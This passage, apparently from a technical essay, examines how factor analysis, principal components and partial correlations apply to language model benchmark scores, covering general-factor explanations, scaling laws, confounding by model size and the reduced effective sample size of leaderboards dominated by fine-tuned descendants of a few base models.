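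In 1904, Charles Spearman explained such correlations by a common cause, as in the one-factor model. If every test has a loading of 0.816 on the general ability, any two tests correlate at 0.816 × 0.816 = 0.67.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without a general ability. If there are 900 unrelated small abilities and each test score is the sum of a random 600 of them, any two tests will share about 400. The correlation between their scores is the number of shared abilities divided by the number each test uses, or about 400/600 = 0.67. More generally, if one test draws on a fraction p of the abilities and another on a fraction q, the expected correlation is √p × √q. This has the same form as the product of two factor loadings, so a factor analysis of Thomson's tests will produce a general factor with loadings of √p and √q.

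The third account, mutualism, comes from a 2006 paper by Han van der Maas and colleagues. The abilities start out unrelated, but they help each other grow, as a larger vocabulary helps a child to learn from books. Give each of the four abilities its own limit, K, unrelated to the other limits, and let each gain a fifth of the level that the other three reach. Growth then stops when

x₁ = K₁ + 0.2 × (x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

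and likewise for the other three. Solving the four equations gives x₁ = (K₁ + 0.5 × (K₁ + K₂ + K₃ + K₄)) / 1.2. Each ability now contains a share of all four limits. If the limits vary equally, the correlation between any two abilities is again exactly two thirds.

All three accounts therefore predict the same table, which a factor model fits perfectly. Unequal correlations don't distinguish the accounts either, because with suitable settings Thomson's account and mutualism can also reproduce the table of two reasoning and two knowledge tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8. Testing more AI models would make the table more precise, but it wouldn't show which process had produced it.

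The common cause of the differences between language models could be training budget rather than an ability. A larger budget buys a larger network, more text and more practice on every popular kind of problem at once. Krakauer contrasts a mechanism that all the models share, such as their architecture, with shared training data and the general tendency of later models to be better. (The research group Epoch AI similarly distinguishes "deep" from "contingent" explanations.) But a mechanism that is identical in every model can't by itself explain why some models score higher than others. At most it explains why extra size or data improves many skills together.

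Interventions could distinguish between these accounts, and are much easier to carry out on language models than on people. Suppose researchers train a model further on arithmetic alone. If there is one common cause and the training doesn't affect it, only arithmetic should improve. If Thomson is right, scores on other tests should also rise, in proportion to the small abilities those tests share with arithmetic. If mutualism is right, better arithmetic should make other skills easier to learn, so gains in those skills should appear as training on them continues.

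Researchers could also compare many training runs at successive stages. If mutualism is right, correlations between skills should be weak early on and then strengthen, a pattern that neither of the other accounts requires. Researchers could also disable small parts of a network. Under Thomson's account, disabling different parts should affect different sets of tests, whereas if there is a single internal capacity, disabling some part should lower every score roughly in line with the loadings. The correlation of 0.54 with model size doesn't distinguish between the three accounts, because a larger network might have a better central mechanism, more small abilities, or more room for skills to build on each other.

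### How the choice of models changes the result

Krakauer collected scores for 39 well-known models released between 2019 and 2025, mostly from their developers' own reports, and split the models by release date. The largest set of results uses four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

| Models included | Number of models | Variance on first component |
| --- | --- | --- |
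| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |
| All with complete scores | 22 | 93% |
| The same 22, release-date trend removed | 22 | 81% |

Krakauer interprets the first three rows as a decline in the general factor. In 2023 every laboratory was building larger models in much the same way, so all skills improved together. Laboratories then began to specialise, especially with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

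The 64% can't support that interpretation. Purely random scores for four models on four tests would put about 60% of the variance on the first component on average, because with so few models some tests will always correlate by chance. The second eigenvalue that Krakauer reports, 1.88, is also too high to be right. The eigenvalues of four standardised tests add up to 4, and the first is 2.56, which leaves only 1.44 for the other three. Krakauer does say that the second factor is unconfirmed and that parallel analysis can't be applied to four models.

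The drop between the first two periods is better supported. With GPQA added as a fifth benchmark, the first component's share of the variance falls from about 92% in the first period to 77% in the second. Each period has seven models, and both figures are well above what random data would give. Krakauer calls this a real divergence between models, but range restriction could also explain it, since a narrow range of test-takers lowers correlations, as Campbell and Fiske point out.

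Suppose four tests each measure general ability plus a separate skill of their own, and each separate skill has a standard deviation of 1. Among models whose general ability has a standard deviation of 3, any two tests correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90, and the first component explains 92.5% of the variance. If we keep only models whose general ability has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation falls to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50 and the first component's share falls to 62.5%. This drop is almost the same as the one from 92% to 64%, even though the tests and the abilities they measure are unchanged and no model has specialised.

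Something like this probably happened between Krakauer's periods. The average score rose from 59% to 80%, and as models near the top of a benchmark, their scores have less room to differ. The first period also lasted thirteen months and the second only six, so the earlier models had more time to diverge.

Differences in release date can also raise correlations. Suppose two skills are uncorrelated among models released in the same year, and scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points within each year. If the average on both tests rises from 40 in the first year to 70 in the second, pooling equal numbers of models from the two years produces a correlation of about 0.69, entirely because the second year's models are better on average at both skills.

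To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model stood above or below the line. The date alone explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA) of the variance. On the five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77% across 19 models, and all ten correlations stayed positive. These results are better evidence than the raw 90% that the general factor is more than progress over time. The adjustment doesn't remove differences in budget between models of the same date, such as a small and a large model released together, so correcting for size requires a separate step.

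Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The expected average after removing the component is about −0.25, whether or not there is any trade-off between capabilities. This is because the five tests have nearly equal weights on the component, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above average on some tests must be below average on others. The negative correlations therefore don't by themselves support Krakauer's interpretation that, beneath the general factor, models gain one capability at the expense of another.

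Only departures from that figure are informative. MATH and GPQA still correlated at +0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53, which may reflect two narrower groups of skills. The general factor hardly changed direction as the sample grew to include new models. The largest change, which Krakauer calls "the great rotation", was 6.4 degrees, well within the range that Maimon and colleagues count as strong similarity.

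### One factor in 156 models, and three tests from neuropsychology

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) repeated the analysis with 156 models' scores on ten newer, harder benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. The general factor is therefore not limited to MMLU or to small models from early 2024. As in the earlier studies, mixing weak and strong models in the sample will make the factor look larger.

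The researchers concluded that existing benchmarks largely measure the same thing, and adapted three tests from neuropsychology to measure something else. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out the rules behind a grid of patterns to fill in the missing one. In the spatial working memory task, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens without searching the same place needlessly. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, the test-taker matches cards by a rule that changes without warning, and must notice the change from the feedback.

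Across ten models, the combined score on the new tests correlated 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.97, so the tests may measure something distinct, but this result doesn't show that they do. Haznitrama and colleagues present the high correlation as validation and also say that the tests measure distinct abilities, but the second claim needs separate support.

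To look for separate abilities, they paired each test with an outside benchmark that should require the same ability. The image version of Raven's matrices correlated 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, a set of abstract puzzles, and only 0.09 with the general average. This is the pattern expected of a separate ability, but the 0.87 comes from only six models. The correlation may also reflect how well models read images, which most of them did poorly in all three tests. Spatial working memory correlated 0.43 with a test of answering questions about a long text, and card sorting correlated 0.24 with a test of switching between tasks. With ten models, neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

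The answer format also changed how models ranked on the same puzzles. On the text version of Raven's matrices with multiple-choice answers, Grok 4 Fast scored 69%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% and GPT-5 scored 54%. When the models had to write out the missing pattern, GPT-5 rose to 60.5% and led the three, while Grok fell to 55.5% and Claude to 38.5%. This may be partly because the researchers had switched off extended reasoning for Grok and Claude on this test, since it used up the space allowed for an answer.

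### Whether human tests keep their structure

The working memory task requires people to remember which boxes they have opened, but the researchers' adapted version gives a language model the full list of earlier moves at every turn, so the model only has to plan. When people were given the same list, their scores improved from 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Scores on the two versions may therefore not mean the same thing for people and models.

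Psychologists call the property at stake measurement invariance, meaning that a test relates to its construct in the same way in different groups. They usually check it in steps, using the factor equation with a starting level added:

score = starting level + loading × factor + error

First, the same questions should load on the same factors in both groups. Second, the loadings should be equal, so that a given difference in the construct produces the same difference in scores. Third, the starting levels should be equal. Otherwise, a person and a model with the same amount of the construct will get different scores, and comparing the two groups' averages is misleading.

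*Plausible but Not Valid* (August 2026) tests roughly the first step by having language models answer four questionnaires in place of people, including one on engagement at work and one on job performance. It compares the factors in each model's answers with those in human answers, using a coefficient that equals 1 when the patterns of loadings match exactly. A value of 0.85 usually counts as fair similarity.

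On the engagement questionnaire, the models' coefficients averaged 0.859, but random rearrangements averaged 0.764, because a questionnaire with 17 items and three factors produces high values by chance. Ten models, with coefficients as high as 0.856, were no closer to the human structure than expected by chance. The job performance questionnaire did keep its human structure. On all four questionnaires, though, the general factor accounted for 8 to 12 percentage points more of the common variance in the models' answers than in people's, so the models distinguished less between the dimensions being measured.

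*Probable but Not Valid* (October 2026) found the same tendency. Questionnaire items had an average correlation of 0.36 in the answers of a typical chatbot-style model and 0.22 in the answers of 263 people. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared three language models with people on two personality questionnaires and concluded that the questionnaires did not validly measure similar traits in the models.

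These results don't transfer directly to benchmarks, because they concern attitudes and personality, where no answer is right or wrong, and because the correlations were computed across many sets of answers from one model instead of across different models. They do show that a factor structure found in people can't be assumed to hold in language models. *Position* (2025) attributes this to calibration, since psychologists estimated the loadings on people and a language model doesn't belong to that population. For ability tests, the closest evidence so far is that the four human categories failed in the 591 models, though no people took those twelve tests for comparison.

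A finer check is to test each question for differential item functioning, which means that people and chatbots of equal overall ability have different chances of getting the question right. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues looked for such questions in a chemistry test and a university entrance exam by comparing students with six chatbots (*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, 2026).

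Invariance can also fail between groups of models. Placing a 2023 model and a 2026 reasoning model on one general scale assumes that the benchmarks have the same loadings for both kinds of model, and seven or eight models per period are too few to check this assumption.

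## Predicting new tasks from a few components, and the role of model size

The studies described so far tried to explain benchmark scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses principal components of scores on standard benchmarks to predict how well a language model will do on a new task. If the components predict well, they have criterion validity, which few of the factors in the earlier studies were shown to have.

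### From compute to capabilities to a new task

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Those resources are usually measured in compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). Llama-2-7B has 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8.4 × 10²² operations.

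Performance usually improves smoothly with compute within a model family, but compute predicts performance poorly across families. OPT-66B, an older model, was trained with about 85% as much compute as Llama-2-7B but answered only 27% of MMLU questions correctly, barely better than guessing, while Llama-2-7B answered 44%. Fitting a separate scaling law to each family doesn't help much, because most families come in only three to five sizes.

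Ruan and colleagues put a short list of capabilities, S, between compute and performance:

S ≈ θ × log(compute) + ν

score on benchmark i ≈ γᵢ · S

accuracy on a new task ≈ σ(β · S + α)

Each language model has its own S, a list of three numbers in most of the paper. The dot means multiplying each capability by a weight and adding the results. σ is the S-shaped logistic curve from item response theory. Each model family has its own θ and ν, so one family can convert compute into capability more efficiently than another. The weights γ and β depend on the tests and are the same for every family. Two models with the same capabilities should therefore do equally well on a new task, however much compute each took.

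The researchers run principal component analysis on the benchmark scores to get the weights γ and each model's S. They then fit β and α on models already tested on the new task, and use the result to predict other models' scores. They don't need to know a model's compute, so the method also works for models like GPT-4, whose developers keep that figure secret.

The main dataset had eight benchmark scores for each of 77 base models (models trained to predict text, without instruction tuning) from 21 families. The benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, ARC-C (school science questions), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and XWinograd (the same in several languages). The first component captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together captured about 97%.

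The 97% depends partly on the scale of the scores. Ruan and colleagues centred the scores but didn't rescale them, so benchmarks with more widely spread scores count for more. TruthfulQA scores ran only from about 32% to 60%, and the benchmark's weight in the first component is 0.08, compared with 0.55 for GSM8K. Three components could miss most of what TruthfulQA measures and still capture nearly all the variance.

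In each of the 12 families that Ruan and colleagues plotted, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² of at least 0.94). The fit is just as close for Pythia and OPT, which have eight models each, as for Llama-2, which has only three and is therefore easier to fit. The slopes differ a lot between families. Ten times as much compute raises the first component by 0.52 for Llama-2 but only 0.13 for OPT.

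### How well the predictions held up

The researchers tested the method by fitting it on weak models and predicting the scores of stronger ones. They usually set the cut-off at the compute of Llama-2-7B, which left 47 models for fitting and 30 for testing. They chose four tasks that earlier work had called "emergent", meaning that small models seemed unable to do them and large models seemed to gain the ability suddenly. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cut-off to a quarter of the usual compute and left GSM8K out of the benchmarks, because the prediction would otherwise have been too easy.

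The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) on the stronger models, in points on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Task | Law based on compute | Law based on three components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1-405B. The formulas again predicted better than compute did, although their predictions for GSM8K with simple prompting were somewhat off.

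They then predicted scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model has to act over many steps. They used instruction-tuned models and held out the top 10% (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard). The typical error was about 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard. That is impressive, but it rests on very few test models, and when the researchers held out the top fifth on AgentBench instead, the predictions were somewhat too low. They could not compare the results with a compute-based law because the compute figures for these models are secret.

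The comparison with compute is also uneven, because the component law only works for a model that has already been built and tested. Predicting how well GPT-4 will do as an agent requires its scores on MMLU, HumanEval and the other benchmarks, while a compute law requires only a number that the developer can choose before training starts. The results show that benchmark scores predict scores on other tasks, and that the relation found among weaker models also holds for stronger ones. The second finding is some evidence that the benchmarks measure much the same things in weaker and stronger models.

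Three components also predicted more reliably than one. So the smaller components do carry information, and the models differ in more than overall strength.

### Why a component that predicts well need not be "reasoning"

Ruan and colleagues call the first component general capability, the second reasoning and the third programming. The second component's positive weights for GSM8K (0.43) and HumanEval (0.40) fit its name. But it has negative weights for HellaSwag (−0.62), ARC-C (−0.30) and Winogrande (−0.30), which the paper describes as tests of commonsense reasoning. Losing 10 points on HellaSwag raises a model's "reasoning" score as much as gaining 14 points on GSM8K. A more accurate name would be "better at mathematics and code than at common sense".

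Some negative weights were unavoidable because principal components must be at right angles to one another. All eight weights in the first component are positive, so every later component must have both positive and negative weights. The researchers also tried a method that allows only positive weights. It produced different components, one of which they again thought could be called reasoning.

Good predictions can't settle which set of components is the right one. The published formula for answering questions in Persian is approximately

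log-odds of success = 2.86 × PC1 + 3.18 × PC2 − 0.19 × PC3 − 5.26

where PC1 to PC3 are the three components. It seems to show that the task draws about equally on general capability and reasoning. Now define two new capabilities, U = PC1 + PC2 and V = PC1 − PC2. The same formula becomes

log-odds of success = 3.02 × U − 0.16 × V − 0.19 × PC3 − 5.26

and the task now seems to depend almost entirely on U. The two versions give identical predictions for every model, so no amount of predictive success could favour one over the other. There are infinitely many such pairs, for the same reason that a researcher can rotate factors without changing the fit.

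The weights on individual benchmarks are also sometimes strange. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, XWinograd, the multilingual pronoun test, has the largest weight by far. Ten more points on XWinograd would raise a model's chance of success from 50% to about 97%, while ten more points on MMLU would raise it only to about 55%. Understanding pronouns presumably doesn't help with subtraction, so XWinograd scores probably reflected something else about how the weak models used for fitting were trained.

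In the two agent formulas, GSM8K has a weight of −0.42 for AgentBench and 2.28 for AgentBoard, while MMLU has a weight of 2.34 for AgentBench and −0.10 for AgentBoard. HumanEval has a large positive weight in both, and Ruan and colleagues conclude that programming ability drives agent performance. That might be true, but training a model further on code and seeing whether its agent scores rise would test it more directly.

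Freiesleben would also require a nomological network, specified in advance, to justify calling a component "reasoning". Ruan and colleagues had none, but they didn't need one to predict performance on new tasks, because a component can be useful for prediction without a theory of what it measures.

### Partial correlation

A second objection applies to all the components and factors described so far. Kearns argues that the dominant factor or component in such studies is mostly a stand-in for model size, including the comprehension factor that Burnell and colleagues found and the general factor of Ilić and Gignac. Within a model family, the first component follows compute almost exactly, and in several of the factor analyses, larger models had higher factor scores. If Kearns is right, these studies use a complicated method mostly to recover a model's size, which developers often include in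 its name.

The standard way to check is a partial correlation. Fit each test's scores to the logarithm of model size, take what is left over (the residuals), and correlate the residuals of one test with those of the other. With straight-line fits, this gives

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁ₛ × r₂ₛ) / √((1 − r₁ₛ²) × (1 − r₂ₛ²))

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the tests, and r₁ₛ and r₂ₛ are their correlations with log size. Suppose that both tests correlate 0.8 with log size and 0.64 with each other. The top of the fraction is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0, so the partial correlation is 0. Among models of the same size, doing well on one test says nothing about the other. If the tests correlate 0.75 with each other instead, the partial correlation is 0.11 / 0.36, or about 0.31.

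This is the one-factor model with log size in place of the factor and both loadings equal to 0.8, except that researchers can look up size.

Model size can explain much of the correlation between tests only if it correlates strongly with them. In Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models, the general factor correlated 0.54 with size, and the tests' average loading on that factor was 0.81. If size is related to the tests only through the general factor, a typical test correlates about 0.81 × 0.54 = 0.44 with size. Controlling for size then lowers the average correlation between tests from 0.73 to about 0.67. On these figures, the general factor mostly reflects something other than parameter count.

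### Nineteen subtasks in 4,395 models

Kearns tested the objection on a much larger sample, using results from the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The sample has 4,395 models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. It includes their results on 19 multiple-choice subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which earlier language models had failed to beat the average human rater. The subtasks include parsing logical formulas, detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them.

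The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64. It was as high as 0.93 between two tasks that both involve recalling attributes from a list, and as low as 0.11 between judging whether statements about sport are plausible and working out who is lying in a chain of accusations. Kearns then fitted scores on each subtask to log model size, using a logistic curve that starts at the score a model would get by guessing. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance. The average correlation between the residuals fell to 0.48.

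Model size explains part of the agreement between the subtasks, but most of it remains after removing the effect of size. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34 (out of a total of 19), so one dimension still captures about half of the variance. The factor doesn't seem to be only a proxy for size.

The remaining 0.48 does not prove a shared ability, because parameter count is a crude measure of scale. Llama-3-8B is barely larger than Llama-2-7B but was trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, so it took more than eight times as much compute. It scored higher on MMLU (66% against 44%), HumanEval (38% against 13%), HellaSwag, Winogrande and XWinograd. Controlling for parameter count would leave nearly all of these differences in place, and they would make the residuals correlate.

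Suppose that subtasks correlate only because each correlates 0.8 with log compute, so any two correlate 0.64 with each other. Suppose also that log parameter count correlates 0.7 with log compute and has no other link to the scores. Each subtask then correlates 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 with log parameter count, and the partial correlation between two subtasks, controlling for log parameter count, is (0.64 − 0.56²) / (1 − 0.56²), or 0.48. The 0.64 and 0.48 match Kearns's two averages. The 0.7 is made up, and the real causes are surely messier, but the example shows that the fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is compatible with scale explaining all of the correlation between subtasks.

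Using compute instead of parameter count would help, but compute is also an imperfect measure. The small model phi-1.5 matched Llama-2-7B on MMLU with about a seventieth of the compute. Ruan and colleagues think the Phi models look so efficient because other models generated some of their training text, and the total excludes that compute. Developers of many commercial models publish neither compute nor parameter count, which makes it hard to adjust for size in results like the single factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found in 156 newer models. Estimates of the effect of size also change when researchers account for who built each model.

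### What the logistic transformation did

Kearns's main analysis compares several factor models with five factors each. The simplest is an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores. The proposed replacement, the structured capabilities model, changes two things. It transforms the scores to undo the logistic curve, and it adds size as a variable that influences each factor:

transformed scores = loadings × capabilities + error

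capabilities = w × log(size) + whatever size doesn't explain

In the ordinary analysis, one factor accounts for 72% of the explained variance. In the structured capabilities model, no factor dominates, and the two largest account for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that including model size shows that the dominant factor is "illusory".

An intermediate analysis in the thesis contradicts this. It transforms the scores but leaves size out.

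| Scores | Size included | Shares of the largest factors | R² of each factor with log size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 0.474, 0.419 |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.534, 0.372, 0.385 |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.379, 0.554, 0.416 |

The 72% factor disappears when Kearns transforms the scores, and adding model size after that changes almost nothing. But the new factors follow size about as closely as the old one did. One has an R² of 0.554 with size, higher than the 0.474 that was taken as evidence that the 72% factor was a proxy for size. If a strong correlation with size makes a factor a proxy for it, the new factors are proxies too.

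The structured capabilities model lets size influence the capabilities rather than controlling for it, so a strong correlation with size is expected. The step that lowered the average correlation to 0.48 did control for size, but it was a separate analysis. The percentages also can't rule out a general factor. Two factors with about 40% each may correlate strongly with one another, and a broader factor could then account for both.

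Why would a transformation break up a dominant factor? One possibility is that the raw scores squeezed together real differences near the top of the scale. Another is that the transformation magnifies noise. It replaces a score B with log((B − c) / (1 − B)), where c is the score from guessing. On a question with two options, c is 0.5. A rise from 75% to 90% is then worth 1.4 units, but a rise from 51% to 55% is worth 1.7. With 250 questions, a model that guesses will land about 3 points above or below 50% by luck alone, so some of the largest differences on the new scale are between models that are all guessing. (Scores at or below the guessing level have no value on this scale at all unless the researcher adjusts them first.)

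This kind of noise affects different models on different subtasks. On easy subtasks, only the smallest models score near the guessing level, while on hard ones most models do. Subtasks of similar difficulty could therefore cluster together. Kearns's three main factors appear to be sorted by difficulty. The first covers simple counting and parsing and rises early as model size increases. The second covers logical deduction and sarcasm and rises later. The third covers tasks with many steps, such as tracking shuffled objects, and appears mostly in the largest models. Kearns interprets these as three capabilities that emerge one after another, but a split into easy, medium and hard tasks would produce much the same pattern.

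### Fit and held-out errors

Kearns offers two other kinds of evidence for the structured capabilities model. The first comes from the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC). Both fall as a fitted model makes the observed scores more probable and rise with each added parameter, so lower values are better. On the transformed scores, including model size lowers the AIC from 222,038 to 218,743 and the BIC from 222,703 to 219,439.

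These large improvements show only that size is related to the scores, which was not in dispute. The version with size uses an extra fact about every language model, and any fact that helps to predict the scores will make them more probable under the statistical model. The penalty for the five extra parameters is only 10 points of AIC and 42 of BIC. To test whether a general factor is illusory, Kearns would have had to compare statistical models with and without one, including size in both. The AIC and BIC calculations also assume that all 4,395 language models are independent, although many are adaptations of the same base models.

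Other measures of fit got slightly worse when size was added. The CFI fell from 0.984 to 0.978, and the RMSEA rose from 0.062 to 0.068, though both are still good or nearly good by the usual standards. This is probably because the model allows size to affect the subtasks only through the five factors, so five coefficients have to reproduce 19 relations with size. The chi-square statistic, which measures total misfit, rose from 1,547 to 2,127, when a rise of roughly 14 would be normal if the restriction were exactly true. Even small departures from the restriction can raise chi-square a lot in a sample this large, but size does seem to affect some subtasks directly as well as through the factors.

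Kearns tested prediction, the second kind of evidence, by leaving out one subtask at a time and estimating each model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted scores on the omitted subtask using the lowest-scoring 80% of models and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared errors, on the transformed scale, were 1.156 for the structured capabilities model, 1.473 for principal components in the style of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.561 for model size alone.

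The structured model predicted 12 of the 19 subtasks more accurately than the principal components did, but the difference between the average errors was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). A paired test would suit the data better because both methods predicted the same subtasks, and it gives a p-value of about 0.18 on the published errors. About 70% of the difference comes from a single subtask, temporal sequences, where the error was 5.879 for the structured model and 10.087 for the components. Without it, the averages are 0.894 and 0.995. The comparison also changes both the method and its input, since the structured model's factors come from transformed scores and the principal components come from raw ones.

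Predictions from size alone had more than twice the error of predictions from the components. If the components were mostly stand-ins for size, both sets of predictions should have been about equally accurate. Ruan and colleagues found the same with compute, which is a better measure of scale than parameter count. The components therefore capture something other than size, which could be real ability, better training data or skill at multiple-choice tests.

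Maimon and colleagues conclude that model size has little influence on seven of their eight factors. Only the factor for truthfulness and instruction-following correlated noticeably with size (0.72), and they say this correlation came mainly from one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. They attribute high scores on the other factors to how well a model's training data and design match the skill.

The rotation Maimon and colleagues used would tend to hide an effect of size, though, because it spreads any general factor across all eight factors. If size correlated 0.7 with a general factor made up equally of eight uncorrelated factors, it would correlate only 0.7 / √8, or about 0.25, with each of them. The sample also had few models with 70 billion parameters or more. Maimon and colleagues accept that adding more models of that size could strengthen the relation between size and the truthfulness factor,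 but doubt that it would for the other factors.

### When removing size removes the capability

The partial correlation has a clear meaning, but whether it is the right measure depends on how model size affects the scores. There are two simple possibilities.

In the first case, size is a confounder. Larger models do better on test 1 for one reason and on test 2 for another, and the tests have nothing else in common. Their scores correlate only because the sample mixes large and small models, so controlling for size removes a misleading correlation.

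In the second, size raises both scores by improving a capability such as reasoning. Suppose that size correlates 0.8 with reasoning and that each test has a loading of 0.9 on reasoning, with no other links between them. The tests then correlate 0.81 with each other and 0.72 with size, so their partial correlation controlling for size is about 0.61. All of the 0.81 comes from reasoning, but a researcher who controls for size would attribute a good part of it to something else. Controlling for size also removes more of the variation in a capability when size determines that capability more strongly.

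The Pythia models are close to the extreme case. They share one design and one training text, and a straight line on log compute explains 99% of the variance in their first component. Removing scale from their scores would leave little but noise, even though the models differ in real ability, entirely because of scale. The largest, with 12 billion parameters, picks the right continuation on HellaSwag 70% of the time, while the smallest, with 70 million, does so 27% of the time, which is close to chance.

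Kearns's equations describe the second possibility, since size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores. Under those equations, a real capability should correlate with size, so it is hard to follow why the correlation would be a reason to call a factor illusory. Kearns does warn that the analysis is observational and gives no rigorous basis for causal claims. We can't tell the two possibilities apart from the scores alone, because with suitable numbers both produce the same correlations among the two tests and size.

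Removing size is still useful when the aim is to separate one capability from another. In the example with two reasoning and two knowledge tests, the reasoning tests correlated 0.85, compared with the 0.72 that a general factor alone predicted. If all the tests correlate 0.7 with log size, the partial correlations are 0.71 and 0.45, so the gap roughly doubles, from 0.13 to 0.25. The larger gap isn't much easier to establish with a given number of models, because lower correlations are estimated less precisely. But it is better evidence on whether, among models of the same size, those that reason well on one test also reason well on the other, by more than their performance on everything else would predict.

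A developer could test the role of scale more cleanly by training many models of the same size, with the same compute, on different mixtures of text. Differences in scale could not then explain any correlations between the models' scores. If reasoning tests still correlated more with each other than with knowledge tests, the cause would have to be the training text, the format of the tests or an ability that the models share to different degrees.

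## Leaderboards full of models built from the same base models

The 4,395 models Kearns analysed came from the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, where people could submit openly available models for testing. Few submitters had trained a model from scratch. Most had modified a base model such as Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. Some fine-tuned it, training it further on a smaller set of examples. Others merged several models by combining their parameters, or compressed a model by storing its parameters less precisely.

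*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) used names, architectures and parameter counts to trace 3,360 of the leaderboard's 4,576 entries to a base model. The leaderboard's own base-model column often listed another fine-tuned model. The Qwen2.5 series accounted for 796 entries, including 332 descended from Qwen2.5-14B.

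### How inheritance can look like a link between abilities

Suppose one developer's training text contains a lot of mathematics and, for unrelated reasons, a lot of carefully formatted documents, while a rival's text contains little of either. A hundred people then fine-tune each base model in ways that affect mathematics and instruction following independently. On a test of each skill, the first family of models averages one point above the overall mean, the second family averages one point below it, and scores within each family have a standard deviation of 1.

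Across all 200 models, the two tests correlate at 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50, but within either family they don't correlate at all. The 0.50 comes entirely from one comparison between two base models. If the first developer had used more mathematics and the second more formatted documents, the correlation would have been −0.50. The standard 95% interval, about 0.39 to 0.60, makes the link between the abilities look well established because it treats the 200 models as independent.

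Effective sample size measures how much information is lost in this way. Put both scores on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that the correlation is the average over all models of one score times the other. If the two scores are unrelated, this average should be near zero, and with n independent models its variance is 1/n. Within a family, the products are themselves correlated, at ρx × ρy, where ρx is the correlation between relatives' scores on the first test and ρy is the same for the second. Each model in a family of m has m − 1 relatives, so the variance grows to (1 + (m − 1) × ρx × ρy)/n. The number of independent models that would give the same variance is therefore

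n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρx × ρy)

With 4,000 models in 40 families of 100, and both similarities at 0.5, the effective number of models is 4,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.25), or about 155. Chance alone could then produce correlations of up to about ±0.16 between unrelated scores, compared with ±0.03 for 4,000 independent models. A correlation of 0.10 would look like overwhelming evidence of a relationship if we counted 4,000 models, but chance could easily produce it with 155.

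| Families | Models per family | Similarity on both tests | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 100 | 0.2 | 806 |
| 40 | 100 | 0.5 | 155 |
| 40 | 100 | 0.9 | 49 |
| 40 | 200 | 0.5 | 158 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.5 | 311 |

Doubling the number of families doubles the effective sample size, but having twice as many fine-tuned models in each family barely increases it. With 40 families and similarities of 0.5, the effective sample size could not exceed 160, however many fine-tuned models were added.

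The formula is rough. It assumes independent families of equal size, and a few very large families would lower the result. It also applies to scores that are truly unrelated, so it is more useful for estimating how easily a false correlation can arise than for estimating the precision of a real one.

The right similarity value also depends on the benchmark. Jin and colleagues found that scores on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) roughly followed the compute spent on the base model, and that fine-tuning made comparatively little difference. Fine-tuning had a large effect on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. Models built from the same base should therefore have more similar scores on BBH than on IFEval. If so, a correlation between BBH and another test that depends mostly on the base model is based on fewer effective observations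 than one between BBH and IFEval.

### Resampling by family

One remedy is to change how researchers calculate a correlation's uncertainty. In an ordinary bootstrap, they draw models at random, with replacement, until they have a sample as large as the original. They compute the correlation in that sample and repeat the process perhaps a thousand times. If the models are independent, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the original correlation is.

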